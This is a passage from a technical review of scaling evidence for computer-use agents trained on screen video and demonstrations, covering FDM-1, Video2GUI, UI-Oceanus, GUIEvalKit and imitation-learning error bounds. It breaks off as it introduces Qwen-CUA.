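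They used this model to label 1,055 hours of YouTube gameplay, which they added to 259 hours of human recordings. The resulting action models were meant for robots. In a simulated test of robot arms, success rose from 84.8% without game pretraining to 96.6% with the human recordings alone, but fell to 92.2% when the inferred labels were added. In a navigation test, success was 75.3% both without game pretraining and with the human recordings alone, and rose to 83.3% when the inferred labels were added. The researchers suggest that handling objects requires precise labels, while navigation benefits more from variety. Because five times as much data improved navigation but worsened object handling, a single scaling curve would hide the difference between the two skills.

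In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) obtained labels with less guesswork by using videos to which players had added a picture of a gamepad whose buttons light up when pressed. They collected 71,000 hours of these videos and trained a model to identify the pressed buttons from the picture, which it did correctly in 96% of frames. They covered the gamepad before training the action model so that this model couldn't learn to copy the button presses from the picture.

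Training on all the video made the action model predict "no action" too often. Magne and colleagues therefore kept only stretches in which the player was doing something at least half the time, which was about 55% of the video. The final collection has 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games. The same filter would probably remove far more video of office work, because office workers spend much of the day reading. Raw hours of screen video may overstate the amount of useful data by a large and unknown factor.

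*NitroGen* plots task completion against the amount of fine-tuning data rather than pretraining data. The researchers left a game out of pretraining, fine-tuned the model on different amounts of play from that game, and compared it with a model of the same design trained from scratch on the same recordings with the same compute. On average, pretraining raised task completion by a relative 10% in one game and 25% in another. With 30 hours of fine-tuning data in the second game, the gain was 52% for combat and 25% for navigation, but only 5% for tasks that depend on that game's own rules. If the same pattern holds for software, video pretraining will help a model more with common elements such as menus and dialog boxes than with features specific to one accounting program.

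### FDM-1 and 11 million hours of video

In February 2026, Standard Intelligence announced FDM-1, which applies the method to general computer use. The company trained an inverse dynamics model on 40,000 hours of screen recordings labeled by contractors, used it to label a corpus of 11 million hours, and trained the action model on part of that corpus. The company calls the action model a "forward dynamics model", although the model predicts the next action rather than the next screen. At the $20 an hour implied by the Minecraft project, contractors would have charged about $800,000 for the 40,000 hours and $220 million for all 11 million.

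The inverse dynamics model starts with all the actions in a stretch of video hidden. Over 16 rounds, it fills in the ones it is most confident about and uses them to infer the others. If a "K" appears in a document, for example, the person almost certainly pressed that key. A keyboard shortcut for copying is harder to infer, so the model can leave it until it has filled in more of the surrounding actions. Standard Intelligence found that typing errors were very common with a simpler training method.

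The action model's video encoder fits 1 hour 40 minutes of video into a million tokens, while the Minecraft agent could process only about six seconds at a time. The company trained the encoder to compress video with parts hidden, and reports that it can still read on-screen text accurately.

The model chooses its output from a fixed set of tokens. Each key press, key release and scroll has its own token. Mouse movement needs more preparation because a cursor can travel any number of pixels between frames. The company splits the movement into horizontal and vertical parts, divides each by the width or height of the screen, and assigns each result to one of 49 bins. The bins are narrow for small movements and wide for large ones, so the model can be precise when the cursor is close to a button. The model also predicts the position of the next click, which helps it move the cursor along an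 accurate path.

FDM-1 did not start from a language model, but its training includes transcripts as well as actions so that it acquires some language and can later learn to follow instructions. Standard Intelligence has about 1.25 trillion tokens of transcripts, close to the 1.4 trillion tokens of text used to train Chinchilla.

The encoder compresses 100 minutes of video into a million tokens, so the corpus of 11 million hours comes to about 6.6 trillion tokens. That is nearly five times Chinchilla's training data, but most of these tokens are input from which the model learns to predict the actions. The company has not said how many actions the corpus contains or how much of it FDM-1 used.

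### What supports the company's claims

Standard Intelligence claims that FDM-1 "consistently improves with scale". The main evidence comes from six internal tests, which cover typing, two kinds of memory, hitting targets with the mouse, operating an interface and computer-aided design. Curves show how scores change during training for a model trained on contractors' labels and one trained on inferred labels, with 5,000 attempts per task at each point.

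The model trained on inferred labels did better than the one trained on contractors' labels at hitting targets, operating the interface and remembering symbols, but it improved more slowly at typing and verbal memory. The company attributes the slower improvement to errors in the inferred labels, which is plausible because key presses, unlike cursor movements, are visible on screen only through their effects. The curves for the contractor-label model stop early because training had begun to repeat the data. The two sets of video also differ in content, so the other model's advantage on mouse tasks may come from more varied video rather than from the labels.

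With 5,000 attempts, the sampling error on a success rate is at most 0.7 percentage points. This is a smaller problem than the fact that a score rising during training mainly shows that the training works. The text of the announcement gives no parameter count, training compute or fitted formula, so it does not establish a scaling law. Because the model's actions are tokens, the company could calculate a loss and fit a scaling law as for text.

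The announcement's text also doesn't report a score on any named public benchmark. The company can run more than a million attempts an hour on 80,000 virtual Linux desktops, so it has the infrastructure to test the model on OSWorld, a benchmark that also uses a Linux desktop. It may not have reported a score because OSWorld tasks begin with a written instruction, and the company describes instruction tuning as a later stage. The announcement's demonstrations show that the model can at least sometimes shape a gear in the design program Blender and find a bug in a mock banking app, but they don't show how often it succeeds.

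In a driving test with less than an hour of fine-tuning data, FDM-1 started at 50% accuracy in choosing between left, right and no key press. It improved faster than a model that had only the pretrained video encoder, so pretraining on actions evidently helped. The 50% figure is hard to interpret because a model that always chose "no key press" might score higher if drivers mostly go straight.

The company's second claim is that it has moved computer use "from a data-constrained regime to a compute-constrained one". In one sense this is probably true. By the 6ND rule, a 10-billion-parameter model would need about 4 × 10^23 operations to go through 6.6 trillion tokens once, nearly as many as were used to train Gopher. At the text ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the corpus would suit a model of 330 billion parameters, which would take about 26 times as much compute as Gopher. That ratio may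 be wrong for screen video, but a small company could easily have more video than it has the compute to train on.

Standard Intelligence's *A Brief Fundraising Update* repeats the claim and announces $75 million in new funding, which the company says will allow "several orders of magnitude" more compute. Taken literally, this implies that training FDM-1 cost well under a million dollars. The upward trends would then come from small runs and be weak evidence of what happens at the scale the company is planning. The company expects the series to reach superhuman performance on general computer tasks, but the update contains no new results. Sequoia Capital, which led the investment, repeats the company's technical figures without independently testing them.

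Data may still be a limit even when there is more video than compute to train on it. The model learned typing faster from contractors' labels than from inferred ones, so better labels would help at the same compute. Eleven million hours of video may include very little of a particular payroll system, and video of a company's internal software may not exist online at all, so a lack of recordings could still limit what models learn about such programs.

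### Tutorials with written goals

Other projects train vision-language models on separate steps extracted from video, each with a screenshot and an action, and don't keep the continuous movement. *VideoAgentTrek* finds when actions occur in tutorial videos, infers the details of each action, and adds a short description of the person's intention. From 39,000 videos, it produced about 1.52 million steps, or 26 billion training tokens, compared with about 8 billion tokens from human demonstrations.

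*Video2GUI* worked on a larger scale and used a general vision-language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to label the actions. It started with the titles and descriptions of 500 million YouTube videos, which two rounds of filtering reduced to 4.16 million videos, or about 300,000 hours. Gemini processed these in segments of up to four minutes and recorded each task, the actions, their times and the reasons for them. It then used sharper images from around the time of each action to find the exact position. In a manual check of 200 actions, over 95% had the right details. The resulting dataset has 12.7 million episodes, each with a written goal, from more than 1,500 applications and websites.

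Token counts are not comparable across these projects. *VideoAgentTrek* has about 17,000 training tokens per step and *Video2GUI* about 1,600 per screenshot, while FDM-1's encoder uses between five and six per video frame.

*Video2GUI* has the clearest published curve of performance against the amount of video. It trained Mimo-VL-7B, a vision-language model, on up to 200 billion tokens from the videos and tested it on grounding, which means finding the screen position that an instruction refers to. Accuracy rose from about 41% to 56.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which uses high-resolution screens of professional software, and from about 55% to 67.6% on OSWorld-G. OSWorld-G tests only grounding, not whether an agent can complete OSWorld tasks. *Video2GUI* found no sign of saturation but did not fit a formula to either curve.

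The rise on ScreenSpot-Pro also overstates the effect of the video, because the researchers trained the model on about 15 billion tokens from existing open datasets after pretraining. They call this stage post-training. The table shows what each part contributed, in per cent.

| Training of Mimo-VL-7B | ScreenSpot-Pro, grounding | AndroidWorld, tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 41.2 | 16.4 |
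| Post-training only | 49.3 | 23.3 |
| Video only | 28.2 | 6.0 |
| Video and post-training | 56.9 | 31.9 |
| Both, without grounding exercises on the video data | 49.8 | 28.4 |
| Both, without whole-episode exercises on the video data | 54.6 | 24.1 |

The curve starts at the original model's score, but its endpoint includes post-training. Compared with post-training alone, adding video pretraining raised the score by 7.6 points, about half of the apparent gain. If every point included post-training, the curve would start at 49.3%. Its slope is therefore unreliable for predicting the effect of another 200 billion tokens.

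Video pretraining raised task success on AndroidWorld from 23.3% to 31.9%, or ten more of its 116 tasks. On OSWorld it raised success from 10.4% to 12.3%, about seven more tasks, which could be chance. Both results only compare models with and without video pretraining, so they don't show how task success grows with the amount of video.

The last two rows of the table show that a model can become much better at finding buttons but hardly any better at finishing tasks, so grounding scores can't replace measures of task completion. Without the whole-episode exercises, the model lost nearly all of its gain in AndroidWorld but kept most of its grounding gain. Removing the grounding exercises instead eliminated nearly all of the grounding gain but left more than half of the gain in completed tasks. Training on video alone also produced lower scores than the original model's, so post-training on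 cleaner data remains essential, as fine-tuning was in Minecraft.

### Learning from changes between screens

Inverse dynamics can also be a training exercise for the agent itself. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling GUI Agents with Visual State Transitions*, a different team from the one that built ScaleCUA, call their method State Transition Pretraining. They cut recorded episodes into single transitions, each with a screen, an action and the next screen, and discard the instructions. One model then learns two tasks on these transitions: inferring the action from the two screens, and drawing the next screen from the first screen and the action. The loss is

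L = L_forward + λ·L_inverse

where λ sets the weight of the action task and is 0.25 or 0.5, depending on the dataset. Afterwards, the researchers fine-tune the model on episodes with instructions. Their base model, BAGEL, can generate images as well as text, which most vision-language models can't do.

The researchers pretrained the model on 320,000 transitions from 18,000 Windows and macOS episodes and tested it on AgentNetBench, which scores single steps on recorded desktop tasks. With fine-tuning on 2,000 episodes, pretraining raised the average score from 64.9% to 67.2%. With fine-tuning on all 18,000, it raised the score from 67.1% to 69.5%, even though the transitions came from the same episodes and so contained nothing new. Some of the benefit must therefore come from the pretraining exercises or from the extra training. The researchers argue against extra training as the explanation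 because fine-tuning had already stopped reducing the loss.

Together, the two results suggest that instructions matter less than their cost implies. Pretraining on all the transitions and then fine-tuning on 2,000 episodes gave 67.2%, almost the same as fine-tuning on all 18,000 episodes without pretraining. For the other 16,000 episodes, the screens and actions alone seem to have been about as useful as recordings with instructions. This is encouraging for training on video, which usually has no instructions, although these transitions had true action labels.

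Liu and colleagues also varied the number of transitions, while always fine-tuning on 2,000 episodes. The score was 64.9% with no transitions, 66.5% to 66.9% with 192,000, depending on whether they chose whole episodes or individual steps, and 67.2% with 320,000. The 0.4-point difference between the two selection methods is about as large as the gain from the last 128,000 transitions. The scores rise with the data, but they don't show whether the trend follows a power law, is log-linear, or is about to level off, and the researchers fitted no formula.

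Training on both tasks worked better than training on either alone. On AndroidControl, training only on drawing the next screen lowered step accuracy by 0.6 points, and training only on inferring the action raised it by 0.3 points. Training on both raised it by 0.9 points, from 71.1% to 72.0%. Gains on phones were smaller than on desktops, possibly because BAGEL had already been trained on similar phone data or because the tasks were easier.

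Since individual steps worked about as well as whole episodes, a program could collect transitions by clicking through software, without people or video. It would record its own actions, so there would be no labels to infer. Liu and colleagues leave this to future work, but the log-linear trends in *UI-Oceanus* come from a similar approach, with up to 5 million examples.

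## Comparing models of different sizes

Most of the experiments on demonstrations and screen video kept the model fixed and varied the data. A developer could spend the same money on a larger model instead. To compare the two options, an experiment has to vary both the data and the model size and use the same test throughout, as *UI-Oceanus* does.

### Size and data in one grid

The UI-Oceanus data comes from mini-programs, small apps that run inside the Chinese messaging app WeChat. For a month, 50 machines operated them by choosing on-screen elements at random, and saved the screens before and after each action. This produced 20.8 million transitions. Filters removed repeats, actions with no visible effect and system errors, which left 3.4 million. Qwen3-VL-235B, a large vision-language model, then described each pair of screens in words.

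In training, a smaller model gets the first screen and the action, and must write the description of the second screen. If the action is a click on "submit" but the form is incomplete, the correct description mentions an error message, so training penalizes a model that always predicts that the click sends the form.

These predictions made up 70% of a training set of about 5 million examples, or 3.2 billion tokens. The rest was general images and text (20%) and grounding examples (10%). The researchers trained seven models on none, an eighth, a quarter, half or all of this set, then fine-tuned each on the same 8,000 navigation examples. The table gives the percentage of actions the models got exactly right on about 8,000 mini-program tasks they had not seen in training.

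| Model | None | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 47.9 | 49.4 | 51.3 | 51.7 | 52.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 57.3 | 58.3 | 59.0 | 59.3 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.1 | 58.0 | 59.6 | 60.4 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 61.5 | 61.0 | 63.7 | 62.5 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 47.7 | 49.2 | 48.5 | 49.6 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.0 | 53.5 | 53.3 | 53.4 | 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 60.5 | 61.6 | 63.2 | 64.2 | 64.8 |

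Increasing Qwen3-VL from 2 billion to 32 billion parameters raised its score by 13.6 points without the interface training and by 12.3 points with all of it. Training on all the interface data added 4.8 points at 2 billion parameters and 3.5 points at 32 billion. Increasing the parameters sixteenfold therefore raised the score roughly three times as much as adding all the data.

That comparison slightly understates the effect of data, because the amount of data starts at zero, so its increase can't be expressed as a ratio and compared with the sixteenfold increase in model size. Going from an eighth of the data to all of it is three doublings, and straight lines fitted to the scores in the table rise by 0.5 to 1.1 points per doubling, depending on the model. With all the data, each doubling of the Qwen3-VL model's size adds about 3 points on average, but the gains are very uneven: 7.3 points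 from 2 to 4 billion parameters, 0.8 from 4 to 8 billion, and 4.2 over the two doublings from 8 to 32 billion.

More training data can sometimes make up for a smaller model. The 4-billion-parameter model trained on all the data scored 60.0%, compared with 58.1% for the 8-billion model trained on none of it. This can save a developer money, because extra training is a one-time cost while a larger model costs more every time it runs. But the 2-billion model with all the data scored well below the 4-billion model with none.

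The paper reports "scaling laws" but fits no formula, so it gives no exponent to compare with those for text and no forecast that a later run could test. A straight line, a power law and a curve about to level off would all fit the results. The non-zero amounts of data span only a factor of eight, the sampling error on each score is about half a point with 8,000 tasks, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model's score drops at two of the increases in data.

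The researchers also found no sign of saturation, which is a fair reading of the table, but the gains are small. At one percentage point per doubling of the data, raising the largest model from 65% to 75% would take ten more doublings, or about 5 billion examples.

They repeated part of the comparison on 149 tasks in live mini-programs. Interface training helped in all four tests, by 5 to 10 tasks each. At the same stage of reinforcement learning, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model completed 30.9% of the tasks and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model completed 38.9%. This difference of 12 tasks could be due to chance, and the two models also come from different families.

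### The same phone tests for more than 30 models

Tests of finished models also provide evidence about size. Qu and colleagues built GUIEvalKit, a toolkit that runs more than 30 vision-language models on five collections of recorded phone tasks. One collection, AndroidControl, is scored separately for high-level and low-level instructions, so each model gets six scores. The table compares a smaller and a larger model from the same family. Each score is the percentage of steps that exactly match the recording, and the last column is a simple average of the six.

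| Family and sizes | AndroidControl, low-level | AndroidControl, high-level | HyperTrack | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-SFT, 7B and 72B | 94.8, 95.1 | 78.0, 79.4 | 75.4, 75.2 | 75.8, 77.7 |
| UI-Venus-Navi, 7B and 72B | 86.2, 85.2 | 68.6, 73.5 | 66.9, 73.4 | 70.4, 73.2 |
| GUI-Owl without reasoning, 7B and 32B | 86.3, 82.5 | 72.7, 76.1 | 67.7, 72.4 | 69.1, 72.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-Instruct, 4B and 8B | 72.6, 72.2 | 58.7, 60.0 | 65.8, 66.3 | 60.4, 61.1 |

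The UI-TARS and UI-Venus models with ten times the parameters scored two to three points higher on average. All four larger models did better than their smaller counterparts on high-level instructions, but three did slightly or clearly worse on low-level ones. Size seems to help models more with working out the next step than with carrying out a step described to them.

Training made a bigger difference than size. UI-TARS-7B, which specialises in operating software, got 78.0% on high-level AndroidControl instructions, while the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 61.4%. AgentCPM-GUI, a specialised model with 8 billion parameters, got 91.3% on CAGUI, a set of Chinese phone tasks from the same research group. UI-TARS-72B, which is nine times larger, got 74.5%. But on HyperTrack, which also uses Chinese apps, AgentCPM-GUI got 54.3%, far behind UI-TARS-72B.

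Qu and colleagues cite UI-TARS as an example of clear gains from 2 to 72 billion parameters. But the 2-billion figures are doubtful. In the published results, UI-TARS-2B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B have the same scores to two decimal places on two measures in five of the six columns. Two different models are very unlikely to match on all ten scores, so one row is probably a copying error.

This error also affects the most surprising result in the benchmark, which is that Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored higher than the 7-billion-parameter version of the same model on high-level AndroidControl instructions (62.62% against 61.40%). Qwen, the developer, lists 63.7% for the smaller model on this test, which suggests that the row does belong to that model and that the UI-TARS figures are wrong. This is weak evidence, because some other entries in Qwen's list look misplaced.

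Even if both scores are right, the reversal of 1.2 points is weak evidence about the effect of size. The AndroidControl test set has 8,444 steps, and GUIEvalKit leaves out those that open an app. Even with every step included, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.75 points if the two models' errors were independent, so chance could explain the result. The choice of test procedure can also shift a score by that much. *GUI-JEPA* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) lists 62.9% for the 7-billion-parameter model from another evaluation, which would put it ahead again.

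Errors in the benchmark matter more. *AndroidControl-Curated* (2025) presents a corrected version of the test, on which five models scored 11 to 18 points higher than on the original. The corrections also reduced the lead of the 7-billion-parameter version of GUI-R1 over the 3-billion-parameter version from 4.8 points to 3.1.

In GUIEvalKit, the smaller Qwen2.5-VL model chose the right type of action, such as a click or a scroll, in 76.6% of steps and the larger one in 73.5%, a gap too big to be chance. When the type was right, the larger model got the details right more often, in 84% of cases against 82%. The larger model may have scrolled, waited or stopped at different points from the recordings, which the test counts as mistakes. A larger general-purpose model therefore won't necessarily score higher on a given test, but this result doesn't show that the smaller one is better at using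 a phone.

### What a parameter count leaves out

Two models with the same number of parameters can need very different amounts of compute for each screen. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare grounding models by the product N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of image tokens per screenshot. By this measure, a 4-billion-parameter model that reads 3,000 image tokens needs as much compute as an 8-billion-parameter model that reads 1,500. They report that training and running times track this product more closely than they track N alone.

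The number of image tokens matters especially on ScreenSpot-Pro, where the average target covers only 0.07% of the screen. An image must be divided into about 1,400 equal tokens before one token covers an area as small as the target. If a larger model also processes screenshots in finer detail, gains from the added detail will appear to come from model size in a plot of scores against parameter count.

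The Phi-Ground models by Zhang and colleagues have fewer than 10 billion parameters. Working alone, the best scored 43.2% on ScreenSpot-Pro and 27.2% on UI-Vision, another test with small targets. When a large model such as GPT-4o first described the target in detail, so that Phi-Ground only had to find it, the scores rose to 55.0% and 36.2%. The small model could evidently locate many targets that it had failed to identify from the original instruction, which matches the GUIEvalKit pattern for high-level and low-level instructions.

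Extrapolating from small training runs can be misleading. In one set of training experiments, giving the model partial credit for predicting a digit close to the correct coordinate sometimes helped with small datasets and small batches, but made no significant difference once training reached millions of examples. A scaling curve measured with this technique would start higher and rise less steeply than one measured without it.

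In *Ferret-UI Lite*, Yang, Dou and colleagues (2025) tried to make a 3-billion-parameter model as capable as possible, so that an agent could run on a phone. The model predicts the target's position, crops the screenshot around it, and predicts again from the crop. It was trained on a wide mix of human and synthetic data, then with reinforcement learning. It scored 53.3% on ScreenSpot-Pro, more than 15 points above UI-TARS-1.5, which has 7 billion parameters. The other 3-billion-parameter models in the comparison scored between 25.9% and 38.1%.

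Scores for models of equal size therefore differ by up to about 27 points. The gains from enlarging the same model were much smaller. GUI-Owl rose from 54.9% at 7 billion parameters to 58.0% at 32 billion, and GTA1 rose from 50.1% at 7 billion to 58.4% at 72 billion. Some of the small model's advantage comes from processing the screen a second time, which takes compute that the parameter count doesn't include.

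Ferret-UI Lite was much weaker at completing tasks. It completed 28.0% of tasks on AndroidWorld and 19.8% on OSWorld, where it only matched the UI-TARS model it had clearly beaten at grounding. Step-by-step reasoning and the second look brought limited benefits. Yang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning helped their small model, but the results depended heavily on the choice of reward. These findings show what one team could do with 3 billion parameters in late 2025, and later training methods may do better.

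### Size or earlier training?

All these comparisons are confounded because a larger vision-language model has usually also learned more from its earlier training on text and images. For example, it may know better what a "reconcile" button does in accounting software. A higher score can come from this knowledge or from a greater capacity to learn from recordings, and a plot of score against parameters does not separate the two.

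The grid in *UI-Oceanus* helps somewhat, because the paper also reports scores for the original models, without the project's training. These models often missed their targets, so in one version of the test a separate grounding model placed the clicks. In that version, Qwen3-VL-2B scored 36.5% and Qwen3-VL-32B scored 61.2%. After fine-tuning, the gap between them shrank from 24.7 points to 13.6. For Qwen2.5-VL, the gap between the models with 3 and 32 billion parameters shrank from 28.6 points to 12.8.

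The larger models thus had their advantage before fine-tuning, and training on navigation examples let the smaller ones partly catch up. After fine-tuning, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model scored 61.5%, almost the same as its earlier score with help on its clicks, so it could apparently already choose the right actions in most of these apps. Some of this ability may still come from recorded actions, if Qwen included them in the model's original training.

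The two Qwen generations include models of roughly the same size that differ in their earlier training. After the same fine-tuning, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 58.1% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 51.0%. That 7.1-point difference is larger than the gain any model in the grid got from the 5 million interface examples. At 32 billion parameters, the newer generation led by only one point. The generations may also differ in design, so these differences can't be attributed to training alone, but they are consistent with the *JARVIS-VLA* finding that better vision-language training led to more completed Minecraft tasks.

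Model size and specialised data also seem to bring different benefits. In a further test, models had to predict what would appear on the next screen.

| Model | Unseen mini-programs (%) | Android apps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 43.1 | 46.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained on mini-programs | 56.9 | 49.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, no extra training | 49.6 | 65.8 |

The specialised small model scored higher than the larger general model on mini-programs but almost 17 points lower on Android. A developer who needs an agent for one kind of software may do better to buy recordings of that software, while a larger model with general training covers more of the software that nobody recorded.

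It is also uncertain how much of the gain from interface training comes from actions. The researchers used the same transitions to train three small models to infer the action from the two screens. The average score fell to 48.2%, compared with 51.0% without any such training and 54.4% when the models learned to describe the next screen. The researchers attribute the drop to the ease of the task and to its short answers, which give little feedback. In Liu and colleagues' State Transition Pretraining, however, inferring actions helped slightly, so the effect depends on the set-up.

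The gain in *UI-Oceanus* therefore came from text written by a model with 235 billion parameters. The wording may have passed some of that model's knowledge of software to the smaller models. The researchers reply that the large model only described changes that had really occurred. They could test whether its knowledge mattered by having a much smaller model write the descriptions and checking whether the gain remains.

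### An experiment that would separate them

A researcher could separate the effect of capacity from that of earlier knowledge by training one network design at four sizes, say from 500 million to 30 billion parameters. At each size, one version would start from random weights and another from the weights of a model trained on text and images. The researcher would train each version on four different amounts of the same recordings, for a total of 32 training runs.

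The benefit of pretraining could be measured in extra recordings. Let f(N, D) be the loss of a model with N parameters trained from random values on D recordings. If the pretrained copy reaches a loss of f(N, D + T), its pretraining had the same effect as T extra recordings. If T hardly changes with N, larger models do better mainly because they learn more from recordings. If T grows quickly with N, much of the apparent scaling law for actions reflects pretraining on text and images, and its slope would not apply to a model trained on screen recordings alone.

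At the text ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the largest randomly initialised model would need 600 billion tokens, so the experiment would have to use screen video or a game instead of the open collections of demonstrations. The randomly initialised models would also be unable to read instructions. To keep this from deciding the outcome, the researcher could leave out the instructions and compare only how well the models predict the next action, or give every model the same ready-made component for reading text.

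Neither Pixels2Play nor FDM-1 contains a large language model. The largest Pixels2Play model played best overall, which is some evidence that size can help without earlier training on language. FDM-1's size is unpublished, so it provides no evidence either way.

GUI-JEPA, Wang and colleagues' model for Android phones, has half a billion parameters and never generates text. Its largest component learned from 189,000 unlabelled screenshots by predicting hidden parts of them as lists of numbers instead of pixels. The model scores every possible action on the screen, such as tapping a button, and picks the one with the highest score. The researchers compared it with a Qwen2.5-VL-7B model they had fine-tuned, giving both the same screenshots and lists of elements.

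On familiar kinds of apps and tasks, GUI-JEPA got 84.1% of steps right with low-level instructions and 61.0% with high-level ones. The Qwen model got 91.0% and 70.9%, even though GUI-JEPA had about 20 times as much training on recorded actions (six passes through 13,594 episodes, compared with one pass through 4,000). But GUI-JEPA was 2.8 to 4 times faster.

This comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effect of having a large language model, because GUI-JEPA has no large language model and also has 6% of the Qwen model's parameters. GUI-JEPA still depends on some earlier language training, since it uses small pretrained text models to process the instructions and match them to button labels. The larger gap on high-level instructions would fit the idea that knowledge from text helps mainly with planning, but the difference in size could also produce it.

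## From predicted actions to completed tasks

In the Atari and NetHack experiments, models with a lower loss also scored higher. There is less reason to expect the same pattern in office software, where one wrong click can spoil a long task and the agent's actions determine which screens it sees next.

### How mistakes build up

Behaviour cloning trains a model only on screens that its demonstrators reached. Once the model acts alone, a mistake can take it to a screen that no demonstrator reached. Suppose it opens the timer page of the clock app instead of the alarm page. If nobody in the recordings did this, no recording shows the way back, and the model's next action is more likely to be wrong too. Each mistake takes the model further from the screens it was trained on.

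Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, discuss the classic bound on this effect, which two of them had proved earlier:

extra cost ≤ T²·ε

T is the number of steps in the task, and ε is the model's chance of a mistake per step on screens the demonstrators encountered. Each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and the extra penalty is the model's total minus the demonstrator's. It can grow with the square of T because the first mistake can happen at any of the T steps and can spoil every step after it.

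Mistakes do compound this badly in some problems. In an example that Ross and colleagues cite, a model predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. During training it receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own last output, so one mistake makes the following outputs wrong. With an error rate of 1%, their formula gives an average of 0.15 mistakes in 5 steps and 9.4 in 50 steps. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the averages would be 0.05 and 0.5.

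The squared term applies to penalties that add up at every step, such as time spent off the track in a racing game. Most software tasks are judged only once, at the end, so an agent can lose at most one task. Dividing the bound by T gives the limit for this case. If the demonstrator always succeeds, the model fails at most a share T·ε of its tasks. At a 1% error rate, that is at most half of all 50-step tasks, however the mistakes are distributed. The independence formula, s^n, gives a failure rate of 39%, so it can be somewhat too optimistic.

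The formula can also be far too pessimistic. If all the mistakes occur in the hardest 5% of tasks, the other 95% succeed. Recovering from mistakes matters even more. If an agent with 95% accuracy per step detects and undoes half of its mistakes, it completes 28% of 50-step tasks instead of the 8% the formula predicts. If it undoes 90% of them, it completes 78%. Both figures ignore the extra steps that recovery takes.

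Ross and colleagues give a second bound that accounts for recovery. Suppose the demonstrator could take over after any wrong action and finish the task with an added penalty of at most u. The model's total added penalty is then at most u·T·ε, which grows in proportion to T when u is a small constant. Opening the wrong menu has a small u, while sending an unfinished email may have a very large one. However, ε in this bound is the error rate on screens that the model itself reaches, and recordings of people working smoothly contain few of those screens.

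Their remedy, DAgger, collects the missing screens. The model acts, an expert labels each screen it reached with the right action, and the researchers add these examples to the training data and train again. After several rounds, the data covers the situations the model tends to get into. DAgger outperformed earlier methods in a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros. For office software, an expert would have to keep correcting the model's work, which costs more than recording the expert's normal day.

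A more recent theoretical result is less discouraging about long tasks. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses behaviour cloning with the loss that action models normally use. It measures the squared Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the whole episodes that the model produces and those that the demonstrator produces. With probability 1 − δ, this distance is at most

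2·log(|Π|/δ) / n

where n is the number of recorded episodes and |Π| is the number of candidate models, one of which must match the demonstrator. The length of the episodes does not appear. This is compatible with the classic bound, which starts from a fixed error rate per step, because a longer episode also contains more examples to learn from. The paper's strongest claims are for demonstrators who always act the same way on a given screen. Office workers don't, and their reasons may not be visible to the model, so the result shows that drift need not get worse with task length, not that it won't.

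### Giving the model its own history

An ordinary offline test gives the model a recorded screen and the recorded actions that led to it. The model has to continue someone else's work, often without the reasoning it would have written along the way. Qu and colleagues developed a semi-online evaluation to reduce this mismatch, and it works through each recorded episode as follows.

1. The model sees the recorded screen and predicts an action, with reasoning if it normally writes any.
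2. If the action exactly matches the recorded one, the model's own action and reasoning enter the history for later steps.
3. If the action does not match, the recorded action enters the history instead.
4. In both cases, the model moves on to the next recorded screen.

In one comparison, all eight models had higher average scores in the semi-online test than in the offline test, by up to 3.7 points. In another test, GUI-Owl-7B became more accurate as more of the history came from the model itself, and its most recent steps helped most. Offline tests therefore understate what some models can do. But the semi-online test can't detect drift, because the model is never shown the consequences of its mistakes.

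The researchers compared both kinds of step accuracy with the share of tasks completed in AndroidWorld. The table gives all figures in per cent.

| Model | Offline steps | Semi-online steps | AndroidWorld tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 56.7 | 55.9 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 60.4 | 62.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 54.5 | 57.7 | 52.0 |
| UI-Venus-Navi-72B | 74.1 | 76.2 | 65.9 |
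| GUI-Owl-7B | 65.5 | 67.4 | 66.4 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 71.0 | 71.7 | 67.0 |

Semi-online accuracy correlated more closely with task completion than offline accuracy did, with an R² of 0.62 versus 0.48. Its rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models, was also higher, at 0.77 versus 0.66.

Six models are too few to establish much. If the two rankings were unrelated, a rank correlation of 0.77 or stronger, in either direction, would occur about one time in ten. The difference between 0.77 and 0.66 comes from one pair of models swapping places. The semi-online test's advantage also depends on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, by far the weakest model in AndroidWorld. When that model is excluded, the R² recalculated from the table is 0.65 for semi-online accuracy and 0.67 for offline accuracy, and the rank correlations are equal. Qu and colleagues say that the method is no substitute for live tests.

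Across the table, models that predict actions more accurately tend to complete more tasks, but the relationship is loose. UI-Venus-Navi-72B is almost nine points more accurate than GUI-Owl-7B on recorded steps, yet the two complete almost the same share of tasks. Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking has the lowest offline accuracy of all the models but completes four times as many tasks as Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

The independence formula can also greatly underestimate how many tasks a model completes. GUI-Owl-7B gets 65.5% of recorded steps right, so the formula predicts that it would complete 12% of five-step tasks, but it completes 66.4% of AndroidWorld's tasks. The two tests use different tasks, but a gap this large probably also arises because an agent in a live test can take a different route from the annotator, or undo a mistake, and still succeed.

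### Training in live software

If recordings contain too few of the model's own mistakes, an alternative is to let the model use real software and reward it for finished tasks. *Qwen-CUA* (Qwen Team and XLANG Lab, 2026) describes a large example. The model works only from screenshots and acts with the keyboard and mouse. It has 397 billion parameters and uses 17 billion of them for each token.

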